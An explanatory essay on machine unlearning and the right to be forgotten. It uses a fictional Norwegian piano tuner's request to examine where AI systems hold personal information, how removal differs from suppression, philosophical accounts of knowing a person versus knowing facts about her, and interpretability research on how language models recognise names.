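# What it means for an AI system to no longer know someone or something

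## What is being asked when someone asks an AI system to forget them?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning research that tries to remove chosen data, information or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) treat as pivotal a 2014 case in which Mario Costeja González sued Google Spain and won the delisting of outdated search results about his past financial difficulties. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a broad right, with exceptions, to demand that companies erase their personal data. Liu (2024) points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that a company can meet such a demand fairly easily when its data is structured, as in a search index. People now send the same demand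 to chatbot developers, but it is much less clear what would count as meeting it.

In a fictional case, Ilse Maren, a piano tuner in Bergen, asks an AI developer to make its model forget her. She went bankrupt in 2009, trades online as Nordtone, and is the only sister of Jonas Maren, who has made no request.

Developers have procedures for letters like Ilse's. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses (a name, an email address, a phone number), links to the relevant chats, reasons for the request and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for a name and email address along with the prompt used, screenshots of the response or any web addresses it cited. Both procedures start from an answer that somebody has already seen, but Ilse's letter is about the system as a whole, and she may never have seen an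 answer about herself.

### Where a system can hold information about her

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) separates three things that people lump together as an AI system's memory: what the model learned in training, the text available to it in the current conversation, and what the application saves for later. Many products also have search tools and filters, which makes five places to check when someone asks to be forgotten.

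The parameters, or weights, are the large set of numbers that make up the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes training as repeated guessing. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned", and predicts the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that later predictions improve. If the training text included the notice of Ilse's bankruptcy and a few pages about her work, the adjustments will have made some words more likely to follow her name, and in that sense the parameters hold information about her. They may hold very little. OpenAI says the people who turn up in ChatGPT's answers as a result of training are those whose information appears multiple times on the public internet, and a piano tuner with one old insolvency notice is not an obvious candidate.

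The text of the current conversation, which engineers call the context, lasts for much less time. Loomba and Leong explain that chatting with a model almost never changes its parameters; the application sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. If a customer pastes in an email from Ilse, the model can answer questions about her as long as the email stays in the context, regardless of what its parameters contain.

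Stored user memory lasts longer. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources that the chatbot can draw on, depending on the plan and region. Suppose a customer once told ChatGPT about Ilse, the tuner who had gone bankrupt. Deleting that chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but does not delete the source. Ilse cannot use any of these controls because the account belongs to the customer.

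A system with a search tool can look up the insolvency notice when someone asks about Ilse, even if it has stored nothing about her. OpenAI warns that removing information from ChatGPT's responses does not remove it from outside websites or search engines.

Filters check the text that goes into a model or comes out of it and block some of it. They can also store information, since a filter that blocks sentences about Ilse Maren's bankruptcy needs her name and some description of what to block. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about Spiderman. An output filter has to recognise the character to block him, so a developer that removed him from the model might still have to keep information about him elsewhere in the system.

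Deleting data from one of these places leaves the others unchanged, and it is hard to tell from outside which one an answer came from. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. He filed a complaint with the help of noyb, a European privacy group. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, reports that ChatGPT later stopped giving the story. noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web for his name, and suspects that the data behind the false story is still among the training data of current models. If that suspicion is right, the search results changed ChatGPT's answer without removing anything from the model.

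Researchers have begun to study the same problem in agents, which combine a model with memory and tools. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a "backflow" in medical assistants, in which a developer removes a patient's data from the parameters but the retrieval mechanism feeds traces left in the memory store back to the model during use. It proposes cleaning the retrieved text before updating the parameters, so that the update does not teach the model the data it is meant to remove.

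In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far forgetting in the model carries over to the agent. They took two language models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and applied three unlearning methods to a twentieth of the material. They then tested the resulting models alone, with a memory store, with a search tool and with both, scoring each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the model Qwen3-8B, one method cut the score for the material to be forgotten from 43.6% to 16.8%, the lowest of the three, but with memory and search attached the same model scored 36.9%, the highest of the three. Lin and colleagues interpret the results with memory as a sign that it can restore answers that unlearning had removed. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the set-up, in which neither the memory store nor the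 search pages held any record of the authors to be forgotten. The score on material the model was meant to keep also rose, from 19.1% to 63.0%, so the extra text may only have helped a damaged model to write answers in the right form. Even so, the method that looked best on the bare model looked worst in the complete system.

### Why a model has no row to delete

In a customer database, forgetting Ilse means finding the row with her name and deleting it. A neural network has no such row. Aslam and colleagues describe its memory as distributed and statistical, spread over the parameters in patterns that people cannot readily interpret. During training, one sentence about Ilse slightly changes many parameters, and millions of other sentences change the same ones. No separate group of parameters stores the fact of her bankruptcy, and changing the ones that matter for her name can also change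 what the model says about other tuners or other people called Maren.

Developers cite this to explain the limits on what they can do. Anthropic says that models do not store text like a database, that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that its ability to find what relates to one person is therefore limited. OpenAI goes further and says that its models keep no copies of their training data. But models memorise some of their training data exactly or nearly so, as Bogen and colleagues note, and can sometimes reproduce it. Even a model that can reproduce the insolvency notice has no separate entry for it that an engineer could find and erase.

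### Forget set, retain set and the retraining standard

The training dataset, unlike the model, works like a database. A developer can delete documents from it and train a new model on the rest. Most definitions of unlearning start from the possibility of retraining in this way.

D is the whole training dataset. The forget set F is the part of D whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set R is the rest. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so a training procedure A can produce somewhat different models from the same data. A(R) is a model trained from scratch on R alone, without F. An unlearned model meets the retraining standard if it behaves like A(R).

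Exact unlearning fully meets the standard. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an unlearning procedure U as exact when U(A(D), F) and A(R) have the same probability distribution. Agreement on a finite set of prompts is not enough, because the definition concerns the parameters that the procedure could have produced. A model could leave a hundred questions about Ilse unanswered and still fail the test.

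Retraining trivially achieves exact forgetting, but it takes a great deal of computation. SISA, a scheme Liu describes, needs less. It splits the training data into N parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When Ilse's request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained her documents, which takes roughly one Nth of the computation of full retraining. But the developer has to adopt the scheme before training begins, and splitting the data conflicts with the usual finding that large models benefit from training on all of it together.

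Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its parameters to bring it close to A(R). Some of these methods carry a mathematical proof of closeness under stated assumptions, but the ones that developers can apply to large language models mostly do not. A simple example is gradient difference, which minimises

−L(F) + L(R),

where L is the model's error in predicting a set of texts. The minus sign reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while the second term keeps the model good at predicting the retain set. The balance is delicate. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, Lin and colleagues found that gradient difference lowered the score on the forget set only from 49.8% to 43.5%. A stronger method brought it down to 27.0%, and dragged the score on the retain set from 50.2% to 34.4% along with it.

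Before any of this can begin, someone must decide what belongs in F. For a request to delete photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the set should contain only pictures of the person alone, or also family photographs and pictures where the person stands in the background. Text about Ilse raises the same difficulty. The insolvency notice clearly belongs in the set, but the reviews of Nordtone may never mention her, and an interview in which Jonas talks about his sister is as much about him as about her. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden also entails unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. Xu and colleagues observe that some requests do not identify any training documents, because nobody knows which records a fact came from. Even a model that was never trained on F may be able to infer part of its contents.

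### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can mean either removal, which takes away the data's influence on the model's parameters, or suppression, which only keeps information out of the outputs. A developer can suppress information by training the model further to avoid a subject, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter or a system prompt, a standing instruction that the application places before every conversation. Bogen and colleagues count most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, even those that change the parameters, because nothing guarantees that the unwanted data has lost its influence.

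Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A model retrained without a certain telephone number might still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like. A filter can block every mention of Ilse without changing the model's parameters. The simplest form of suppression is to instruct the model to pretend that it does not know her. Liu argues that this works best for famous people, since the model has to know a subject well to feign ignorance of it. For an obscure person, it can backfire. An instruction never to mention that Ilse Maren of Bergen went bankrupt in 2009 puts that fact into the context of every conversation, where a clever question might draw it out.

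The remedy available to people like Ilse is mostly suppression. OpenAI says a successful request keeps the information out of ChatGPT's responses, and does not mention any change to the parameters. Heise online reported that in an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts.

### What it means for a system to know something

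Asking whether a system has forgotten Ilse assumes that it once knew her in some sense. Aslam and colleagues propose a minimal definition, by which a system knows something if and only if it has encoded it in a way that lets it retrieve, reproduce or act on it under appropriate conditions. The definition makes no claim about consciousness, belief or any other mental state. It covers actions as well as speech, so a system that never mentions the bankruptcy but recommends other tuners because of it still knows about the bankruptcy in this sense.

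Aslam and colleagues also keep the word "knowledge" for what is true and use "information" for anything encoded that could change a user's mind, accurate or not. The story about Holmen was only information. Ilse's bankruptcy happened, so both words fit.

A good deal depends on the phrase "under appropriate conditions". One user types her name, another uploads a photograph of her, a third asks who is behind Nordtone or whether Jonas Maren has a sister. Each of these is an access route, a way of getting at information that the system holds, and the system may respond to some of them and not to others. Ilse's one-sentence request does not specify which routes she wants closed. She could mean at least four things:

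- The system should give no answers to her name. A filter on the words "Ilse Maren" might achieve this, and a question about Nordtone would pass straight through it.
- The system should not recognise her face. This matters for models that accept images, and a block on her name does not settle it, since a user can upload a photograph without typing a word.
- The system should hold no facts about her, whatever question a user asks. The developer would then have to deal with the parameters, the stored memories and the search results as well as the answers. She might also want something narrower. In an invented case from Aslam and colleagues, a man named Dorian wants a model to lose false allegations of fraud against him, while the developer tries to preserve what it can say about his business and his gardening. Ilse could likewise ask the developer to remove only the bankruptcy.
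- The system should have no way to work the facts out. If it knows that Jonas has one sister and finds a page about the bankruptcy of Jonas Maren's sister, it can put the two together without having kept anything under Ilse's name. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict what the system knows about Jonas.

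## How does knowing someone differ from knowing facts about them?

Ilse asked the developer to make its model forget her, which is not quite the same as asking it to forget that she went bankrupt. English uses "know" for both people and facts, but other languages have separate verbs. German has *kennen* for knowing a person and *wissen* for knowing a fact, French has *connaître* and *savoir*, and Norwegian has *kjenne* and *vite*. The philosopher Matthew Benton, in *Epistemology Personalized* (2017), finds signs of the distinction in English grammar too. "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted knows John" is a good sentence, but it sounds wrong when shortened to "Hannah knows that penguins waddle, and Ted, John". If a model can know people as well as facts about them, it could stop knowing a person while still knowing facts about her, or forget the facts and still know her.

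### Russell on acquaintance and description

Bertrand Russell drew the best-known version of the distinction in *Knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description* (1911) and explained it again in chapter 5 of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In Russell's sense, a person is acquainted with something if they are directly aware of it, without inferring it or relying on any truths about it. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with its particular shade of brown. Hearing that the colour is rather dark tells them a truth about it but does not help them know the colour itself any better. They know the table, however, only as whatever physical object is causing their sensations of colour, shape and hardness.

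The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description explains that Russell used doubt to test whether someone is acquainted with a thing. A person looking at a table could have exactly the same sensations in a dream, with no table in the room, so they are not acquainted with the table. They are acquainted with the sensations, which they cannot doubt in the same way. By this test, people are acquainted only with their own sensations, memories, thoughts and feelings, with general qualities such as whiteness, and probably with themselves. They are not acquainted with other people, whose bodies are physical objects like the table and whose minds they learn about only through what they see and hear of those bodies.

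To know something by description is to know that exactly one thing has a certain property, usually without being acquainted with that thing. On Russell's analysis, "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and that it is G, or in symbols

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx).

If F is "tuner who trades as Nordtone" and G is "went bankrupt in 2009," someone could know that the resulting statement is true without having met Ilse or heard her name.

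Russell's example is Otto von Bismarck. If people are acquainted with themselves, Bismarck could make judgements directly about himself. His friends were acquainted only with certain sights and sounds, and knew him by description, as the man connected with them. That is as near as anyone can come to acquaintance with another person. Those of us who never met him may think of him as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire". The man in the iron mask is further from acquaintance, because we know various things about him but not who he was. The longest-lived of men is further still, because we know only what follows from the words.

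Russell thought that ordinary names usually work as descriptions too. Two people talking about Bismarck may have different descriptions in mind, but they understand each other because both descriptions fit the same man. The least informative description uses only the name. Someone may think of Julius Caesar merely as the man whose name was "Julius Caesar", where the name is just a sound or a written shape that they have come across.

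On this strict view, even Jonas knows his sister only by description. Only Ilse could be acquainted with Ilse, so nobody else could lose that acquaintance, and a letter asking others to forget her can only be about facts and descriptions. The view is consistent, but it is not what people mean when they say they know somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* warns that examples like Russell's are misleading because they rely on the everyday contrast between what we know first hand and what we have only heard or read, while the theory denies that we are acquainted even with a table in front of us.

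### Knowing a person

Benton tries to give an account of the everyday notion. A later paper, *The Epistemology of Interpersonal Relations*, lists three grades of personal involvement:

- In the first grade, one learns facts about a person without perceiving them, mostly from what other people say or write.
- In the second grade, one perceives the person, perhaps through a camera, and so learns what they look like and how they behave as well as facts about them.
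- In the interpersonal grade, one treats the person as a "you", sharing one's own thoughts, words, attitudes or emotions and attending to theirs.

For Benton, S knows R personally only if they have had reciprocal contact in which each treated the other in this last way. In one of his cases, Juan and Julia have sat on the same large committee for years. Each knows the other's name and job and has heard the other speak, but they have never addressed each other, and it seems right to say that they do not know each other. A biographer may learn more facts about a dead man than the man knew about himself without ever having known him. Pen pals who have never met can know each other if they receive and answer each other's letters.

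So someone can know a person without knowing many facts about them, and vice versa. If a con man deceives a woman about nearly everything in his life, she still knows him on Benton's view, because she has been dealing with a real person all along. Ilse's regular customers could know her well without knowing about the bankruptcy, and a credit agency could have her whole file without knowing her at all.

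Benton also considers how we stop knowing someone. When someone dies, we say "I knew her well", in the past tense, but "I know that she loved cats", in the present. Benton holds that if one of two friends loses every memory of the other, neither knows the other any longer, although the second still knows all the facts about the first. This follows from a principle of symmetry, that S knows R only if R knows S. The principle is the least convincing part of the account, because a woman whose father no longer remembers her at all would be surprised to hear that she has stopped knowing him. In a later paper, Benton says that little in its argument depends on the principle.

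Some philosophers object that knowing a person is just knowing enough facts about them, learned in the right way. Benton's grammatical tests do not settle this, since they have exceptions ("Walter knows London, and its people" sounds fine). A better argument comes from swapping names and descriptions. If Mark knows Sue personally, and Sue is the department chair, then Mark knows the department chair, even if he does not know she holds the post. But he can know who Sue is without knowing who the department chair is. Knowing facts about a person, unlike knowing the person, therefore depends on how the person is presented, as we would expect from Gottlob Frege's account of modes of presentation.

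### Knowing who someone is

It makes sense to say "I know who Rebecca is, but I don't know her personally", so knowing who someone is must be knowledge of facts. It is less obvious which facts are enough. Steven Boër and William Lycan argued in *Knowing Who* (1986) that knowing who someone is means having an answer to "Who is she?" that serves the asker's purpose.

Suppose a chatbot's only information about Nordtone is that the person behind it is a tuner in Bergen who is good with old uprights. If a customer with an old upright asks who is behind Nordtone, that answer is all she needs. A creditor with an unpaid invoice from 2009 asks the same question and gets the same answer, but needs a legal name and an address. For this purpose, the chatbot does not know who Nordtone is, although its information is the same in both conversations. A different chatbot that had only Ilse's full name, date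 of birth and insolvency case number would satisfy the creditor but be of no use to the customer.

If Boër and Lycan are right, "the model no longer knows who she is" is incomplete until someone specifies a purpose. Their view doesn't give that choice to the developer, who could otherwise declare success too easily by picking a purpose the model now fails to serve. Ilse presumably has particular people in mind, such as lenders or new customers looking her up, and their purposes are what matter for her request.

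### Whether a model can be acquainted with anyone

The case against a language model knowing a person is that it receives text, and sometimes images, but never meets anyone. Acquaintance in Russell's sense is direct awareness, and there is no good evidence that a model is aware of anything. Even if it were, it would not be directly aware of Ilse, any more than Jonas is. Training doesn't satisfy Benton's conditions either, because the court that published the insolvency notice was not addressing the model, and the model did not reply.

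Benton counts an experience as first hand if it does not pass through somebody else's mind, and a photograph passes through a camera rather than a mind. A model trained on pictures of Ilse therefore comes closer to the second grade of involvement than one trained on articles about her, if it makes sense to say that such a model perceives anything.

The case is harder if Ilse talks to the chatbot herself. She would address it as "you" and it would answer, so the contact would run both ways. Benton discusses someone who begins to suspect that an online friend is an AI bot, and assumes for the example that a bot is not a person and so cannot be known personally. Anyone who doubts this would have to show that the chatbot has thoughts or attitudes of its own to share. Even then, the encounter would normally be recorded only in the context or saved memories, not in the parameters.

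Saul Kripke's account of names describes a weaker relation than knowing someone, which is being able to refer to them. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke rejected the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description in the speaker's mind. Parents name a baby, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Someone who learns the name this way can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about them, or having false beliefs about them. Kripke imagines that Kurt Gödel stole the proof of his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. People who know Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem would still be referring to Gödel when they use his name, so their claim that he proved it would be false.

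A chain of this kind connects Ilse to the model. Her parents named her, a court used the name in a notice, the notice went into the training data, and training on that data adjusted the model's parameters. Such chains help to explain why Arve Hjalmar Holmen had grounds to complain when ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer. If a name referred to whoever fitted the description attached to it, the story would not have been about him, because he did not fit the description.

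Kripke also requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is doubtful that a model intends anything. The intentions of the people who wrote the training text, and of the users who read the answers, may be enough to keep the name attached to Ilse. This is plausible when an answer repeats what somebody wrote, but harder to defend when the model combines a common first name and surname and the result happens to be someone's name.

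These views differ on what it would take for the model to stop knowing Ilse. If knowing her means being acquainted with her, or knowing her personally, the model never knew her, so it cannot stop. If it means standing at the end of a causal chain from her, the model cannot stop knowing her either, because no later change to its parameters alters the fact that it was trained on her data. The developer could train a new model without that data, as in the retraining standard, and the new model would lack this causal history. But as soon as a user typed her name, the prompt would create a new causal chain from her to that model.

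The causal relation is also too weak to count as knowledge. It explains whom a name refers to, but a speaker can use a name correctly while knowing nothing else about the person. Researchers have to look at how a model uses the name to find something that the model could have and then lose.

### Recognising a name and recalling facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last piece of each name. To interpret this state, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each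 direction, or feature, may correspond to something people can recognise.

For each feature, they measured how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose the features that best distinguished the two across all four types of entity. One feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

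This does not yet separate recognising a name from having facts about its bearer, because Ferrando and colleagues had used the facts to decide which names were known. The better evidence comes from what they did next. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the internal state x,

x_new = x + αd,

and watched how the answers changed. With the "unknown" feature added, the smaller model declined almost all questions about unknown entities, which it had previously declined only some of the time, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. With the "known" feature added, it invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. Neither intervention added or deleted any facts in the parameters. Part of the explanation is that the "unknown" feature makes later components of the model, which normally fetch a person's attributes, pay less attention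 to the name. The interventions were large, though, with an added vector about twice the size of the internal state itself, and the effects were weaker in the bigger Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks about someone, features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that inhibit them. When asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name that does not activate the "known answer" features, the model said it did not know who he was. When the researchers artificially activated those features, it replied that Batkin played chess. The paper suggests that some ordinary hallucinations happen this way, when the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person.

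Other models also answer despite internal signs that they should not. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions that could not be answered from the information available. The models' internal states carried information about this, but the models still leaned towards answering in 27% of cases on average. Few of the questions involved recognising a person, so the result is better evidence of a general gap between internal signals and answers than of anything specific to names.

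Recognition also seems to come in degrees. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish people and places, from famous to obscure, and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier computed a familiarity score from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. The score separated real from invented names in every family of models. In models adapted to Polish, it also rose with the number of people who looked up the entity on Wikipedia, with average rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the other models, the correlation never exceeded 0.11.

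Brzezinka then repeated Ferrando and colleagues' kind of intervention on the newer Gemma-4-12B, using an earlier and smaller set of names. Moving the internal state along the familiarity direction could make the model decline 100% of questions about well-known entities, up from 24%, or none about unknown ones, down from 73%. But familiarity is a poor guide to whether an answer will be true. In an example from Brzezinka's earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the signal studied there can show that a model does not recognize the name "Roman Lewandowicz", but not that it is about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

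Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, come closest to making a model forget one person. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the single neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across different prompts about it. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they then multiplied that neuron's output by a negative number. On a scale where 1 is normal recall, doing this to Barack Obama's neuron lowered his score to 0.123 and left Donald Trump's at 0.996. The procedure had this kind of selective effect for 131 of the 200 entities.

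They also tried the opposite by replacing the name in a question with the letter X, giving X an average internal state for entities, and activating the original entity's neuron at that position. On questions the model could answer when given the name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflated the result.

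This is good evidence that a model can still hold facts about someone when the name no longer retrieves them. The experiment changed none of the model's parameters, so ending the intervention restores normal recall. The result may not generalise far, because the effects were much less consistent in most of the other models, and all the entities were popular. Entities can also share a neuron. The published list has the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one neuron for both Troy and Helen of Troy. If Ilse Maren and Jonas Maren shared a neuron, suppressing it to block recall of Ilse could also affect what the model says about Jonas.

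A model can also hold facts that a question fails to bring out. *Before the Word* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a model held more factual knowledge internally than it expressed in its answers. Similarly, *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) finds that recognition is the bottleneck when models answer questions about an entity in an image, and it counts how many of the questions they failed they can answer once given the entity's name.

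Li and Shi (2026) show in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* that asking a model whether it knows someone is unreliable. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things, and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed or taken from the question. For some of these people and things, they also asked models which of two they recognised better. The models' choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known each name was across all 36 models, but had almost no relation to what the particular model had shown it knew. A model may therefore deny knowing Ilse mainly because piano tuners are rarely famous.

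Li and Shi's measure treats recognition as the ability to state a fact, which suits their purpose but would hide the difference between losing recognition and losing facts. The internal experiments show that a developer could change a model's response to a name without changing the facts it holds, so recognition and facts are separate targets for removal. If the developer removes every fact about Ilse, including the bankruptcy, but her name remains familiar, the model may still try to answer and may make something up. The account of Michael Batkin would predict this, though none of these experiments tested it on a model after unlearning. An invented crime could harm Ilse more than a real bankruptcy. If the developer removes only the recognition, the model may say that it has never heard of Ilse Maren and still produce the insolvency notice when someone asks about Nordtone.

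People will want a model to forget different things. Ilse still needs customers, so she might want it to forget only the bankruptcy. Someone hiding from a violent former partner would want it to forget the facts about them and also stop recognizing them. A developer who has only checked that the model answers "I don't know" cannot promise them that it has done both.

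## Can a system know a person under one name and not another?

A customer who has used Nordtone for years may not know that Ilse Maren owns it. Telling him that the owner of Nordtone is Ilse Maren gives him new information, while telling him that Ilse Maren is Ilse Maren does not, even though both sentences say only that one woman is herself.

Frege started from this difference in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). Anyone can tell without looking at the sky that the morning star is the morning star, but astronomers had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, even though both names stand for Venus. If a name contributed nothing to a sentence except the thing it stands for, these two statements would mean the same, and nobody could know one without knowing the other. Frege concluded that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The sense contains a mode of presentation, a way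 of thinking of the object. One object can have many, and a person can think of it in two of these ways without realising that it is the same object.

Kripke argued in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) that descriptions, such as "the bright object in the evening sky", cannot fully explain modes of presentation. Many people can say only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator, and can say only the same about Tully. They attach the same description to both names but can still wonder whether the names refer to one orator or two. A language model might likewise give the same few facts for "Ilse Maren" and for "Nordtone" without connecting the two names, so a developer cannot tell whether it has connected them just by comparing those facts.

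### Ortcutt and Pierre

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, described a man named Ralph who has glimpsed someone in a brown hat several times in suspicious circumstances and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows of a grey-haired, respectable citizen, Bernard J. Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing once at the beach. Ralph does not know that they are the same man. The puzzle is whether he believes that Ortcutt is a spy.

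If we say that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy, we have to reconcile this with Ralph's sincere statement that Ortcutt is no spy. We could instead say only that Ralph believes the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is one. But if the truth of these reports depends on their wording, they no longer connect Ralph with Ortcutt himself, and we can no longer say, as we ordinarily would, that there is someone whom Ralph suspects.

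Quine responded by distinguishing two kinds of belief report. "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" relates Ralph to a whole proposition, and replacing the description with "Ortcutt" can make a true report false. "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" relates Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy, and it stays true whatever we call Ortcutt. An awkward consequence is that Ralph also believes of Ortcutt that he is not a spy. Quine accepted both reports. They do not imply that Ralph contradicts himself, because it does not follow that he believes of Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy.

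Kripke's example is harder to tidy up. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about London and says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours without ever translating, and says "London is not pretty". He takes back nothing that he said in French, because he assumes that Londres and London are different cities. Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, and finds every available answer unacceptable:

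- If we disregard what he says in French, we have to say that he has given up a belief, although he has not changed his mind about anything.
- If we disregard what he says in English, we run into a thought experiment. Suppose an electric shock destroyed all his memories of France and of French. He would then be just like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. A shock that only destroys memories cannot give someone a new belief, so he must have had this one already.
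- If we disregard both, we face both difficulties.
- If we accept both, we accuse Pierre of contradicting himself, although he might be a brilliant logician. Logic alone could never show him the mistake, because what he lacks is information.

Better descriptions would not show Pierre that London and Londres are the same city. He may believe in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, and believe the same in French of Londres, yet still think they are two cities if he supposes that "England" and "Angleterre" name different countries. McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, argues that the puzzle does not depend on names or on belief in particular, since Pierre could have formed his two opinions on two visits to the city. Similarly, two photographs of Ilse taken twenty years apart could work like two names.

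Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, turned Frege's idea into a test for a language model. They put questions to GPT-3.5, had the model translate or paraphrase them, and compared its answers to the two versions. A model that can translate a question ought to treat both versions as the same question. They scored consistency separately from accuracy, so answering "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German counted as consistent even when the right answer was Rabat. The model was inconsistent even on simple facts. This shows that a language model can be in something like Pierre's position, but GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about how often current models are.

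### Two readings of "forget Ilse Maren"

Quine noticed that wanting is ambiguous in a related way. "I want a sloop" can mean that there is a particular sloop I want, or only that I want to have some sloop or other:

∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I want x)

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x).

Ilse has a particular person in mind, unlike someone who wants just any sloop, but her request can still be about that person in either of the ways Quine distinguished for Ralph's beliefs. On what I will call the person reading, she is asking the developer to make the system forget her, however a user refers to her. "Forget the owner of Nordtone" and "forget Jonas Maren's sister" would then be the same request. On the name reading, she is asking the developer to remove whatever the system associates with the words "Ilse Maren", so using different words would make it a different request.

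The name reading is much easier to carry out. The developer can search the training data, stored memories and retrieved web pages for two words, block those words in questions and answers, and test the result with prompts that contain them. But this would also remove anyone else called Ilse Maren, such as a dentist in Tromsø, and would leave the reviews of Nordtone in place.

Under the "person" reading, the developer first has to find out which names, pictures and descriptions refer to this Ilse. It needs identity statements of the kind that interested Frege, such as "Nordtone is Ilse Maren's business". The model is not a reliable source for these statements, since it may hold facts under both names without having connected them. Ilse can supply them herself, but the developer would then know more about her life than it did before she wrote. The developer must also distinguish her from the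 dentist, whose records it should keep.

The name reading is sometimes what a person wants. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about the dentist by describing Ilse's bankruptcy. The dentist has no reason to care whether the system keeps the facts about Ilse, as long as it stops attaching them to the name they share. The name reading would serve Ilse poorly, because lenders and customers can look her up in other ways.

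### Elga and Rayo's access tables

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) developed a model that can record such differences. Their opening example is the reverse phone book, which hackers prized in the early 1980s. It listed the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sorted them by number, so a hacker who had a number could find the name at once instead of reading through hundreds of pages. Both books contained the same information, but each made it accessible for a different purpose. Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean immediately available, and they count false information as information.

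Human memory can work like this as well. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans and cannot remember. Elga and Rayo represent him with an access table, which pairs each elicitation condition, or situation in which he has to act, with the information available to him in it:

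| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment number | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | No relevant information |
| Further conditions | Whatever he can access in each |

Given what Jack wants, the table predicts that he can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden but cannot greet her by name through the door of 23-H. A single statement about what he believes could not predict both. If we say he believes the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if we say he does not, he should be able to answer neither.

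Their other example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most people find this hard, although they can spell "dreamt" and would say they already knew it if told the answer. Elga and Rayo suggest that solving the puzzle makes something people already knew accessible for a new purpose, without giving them new information about English.

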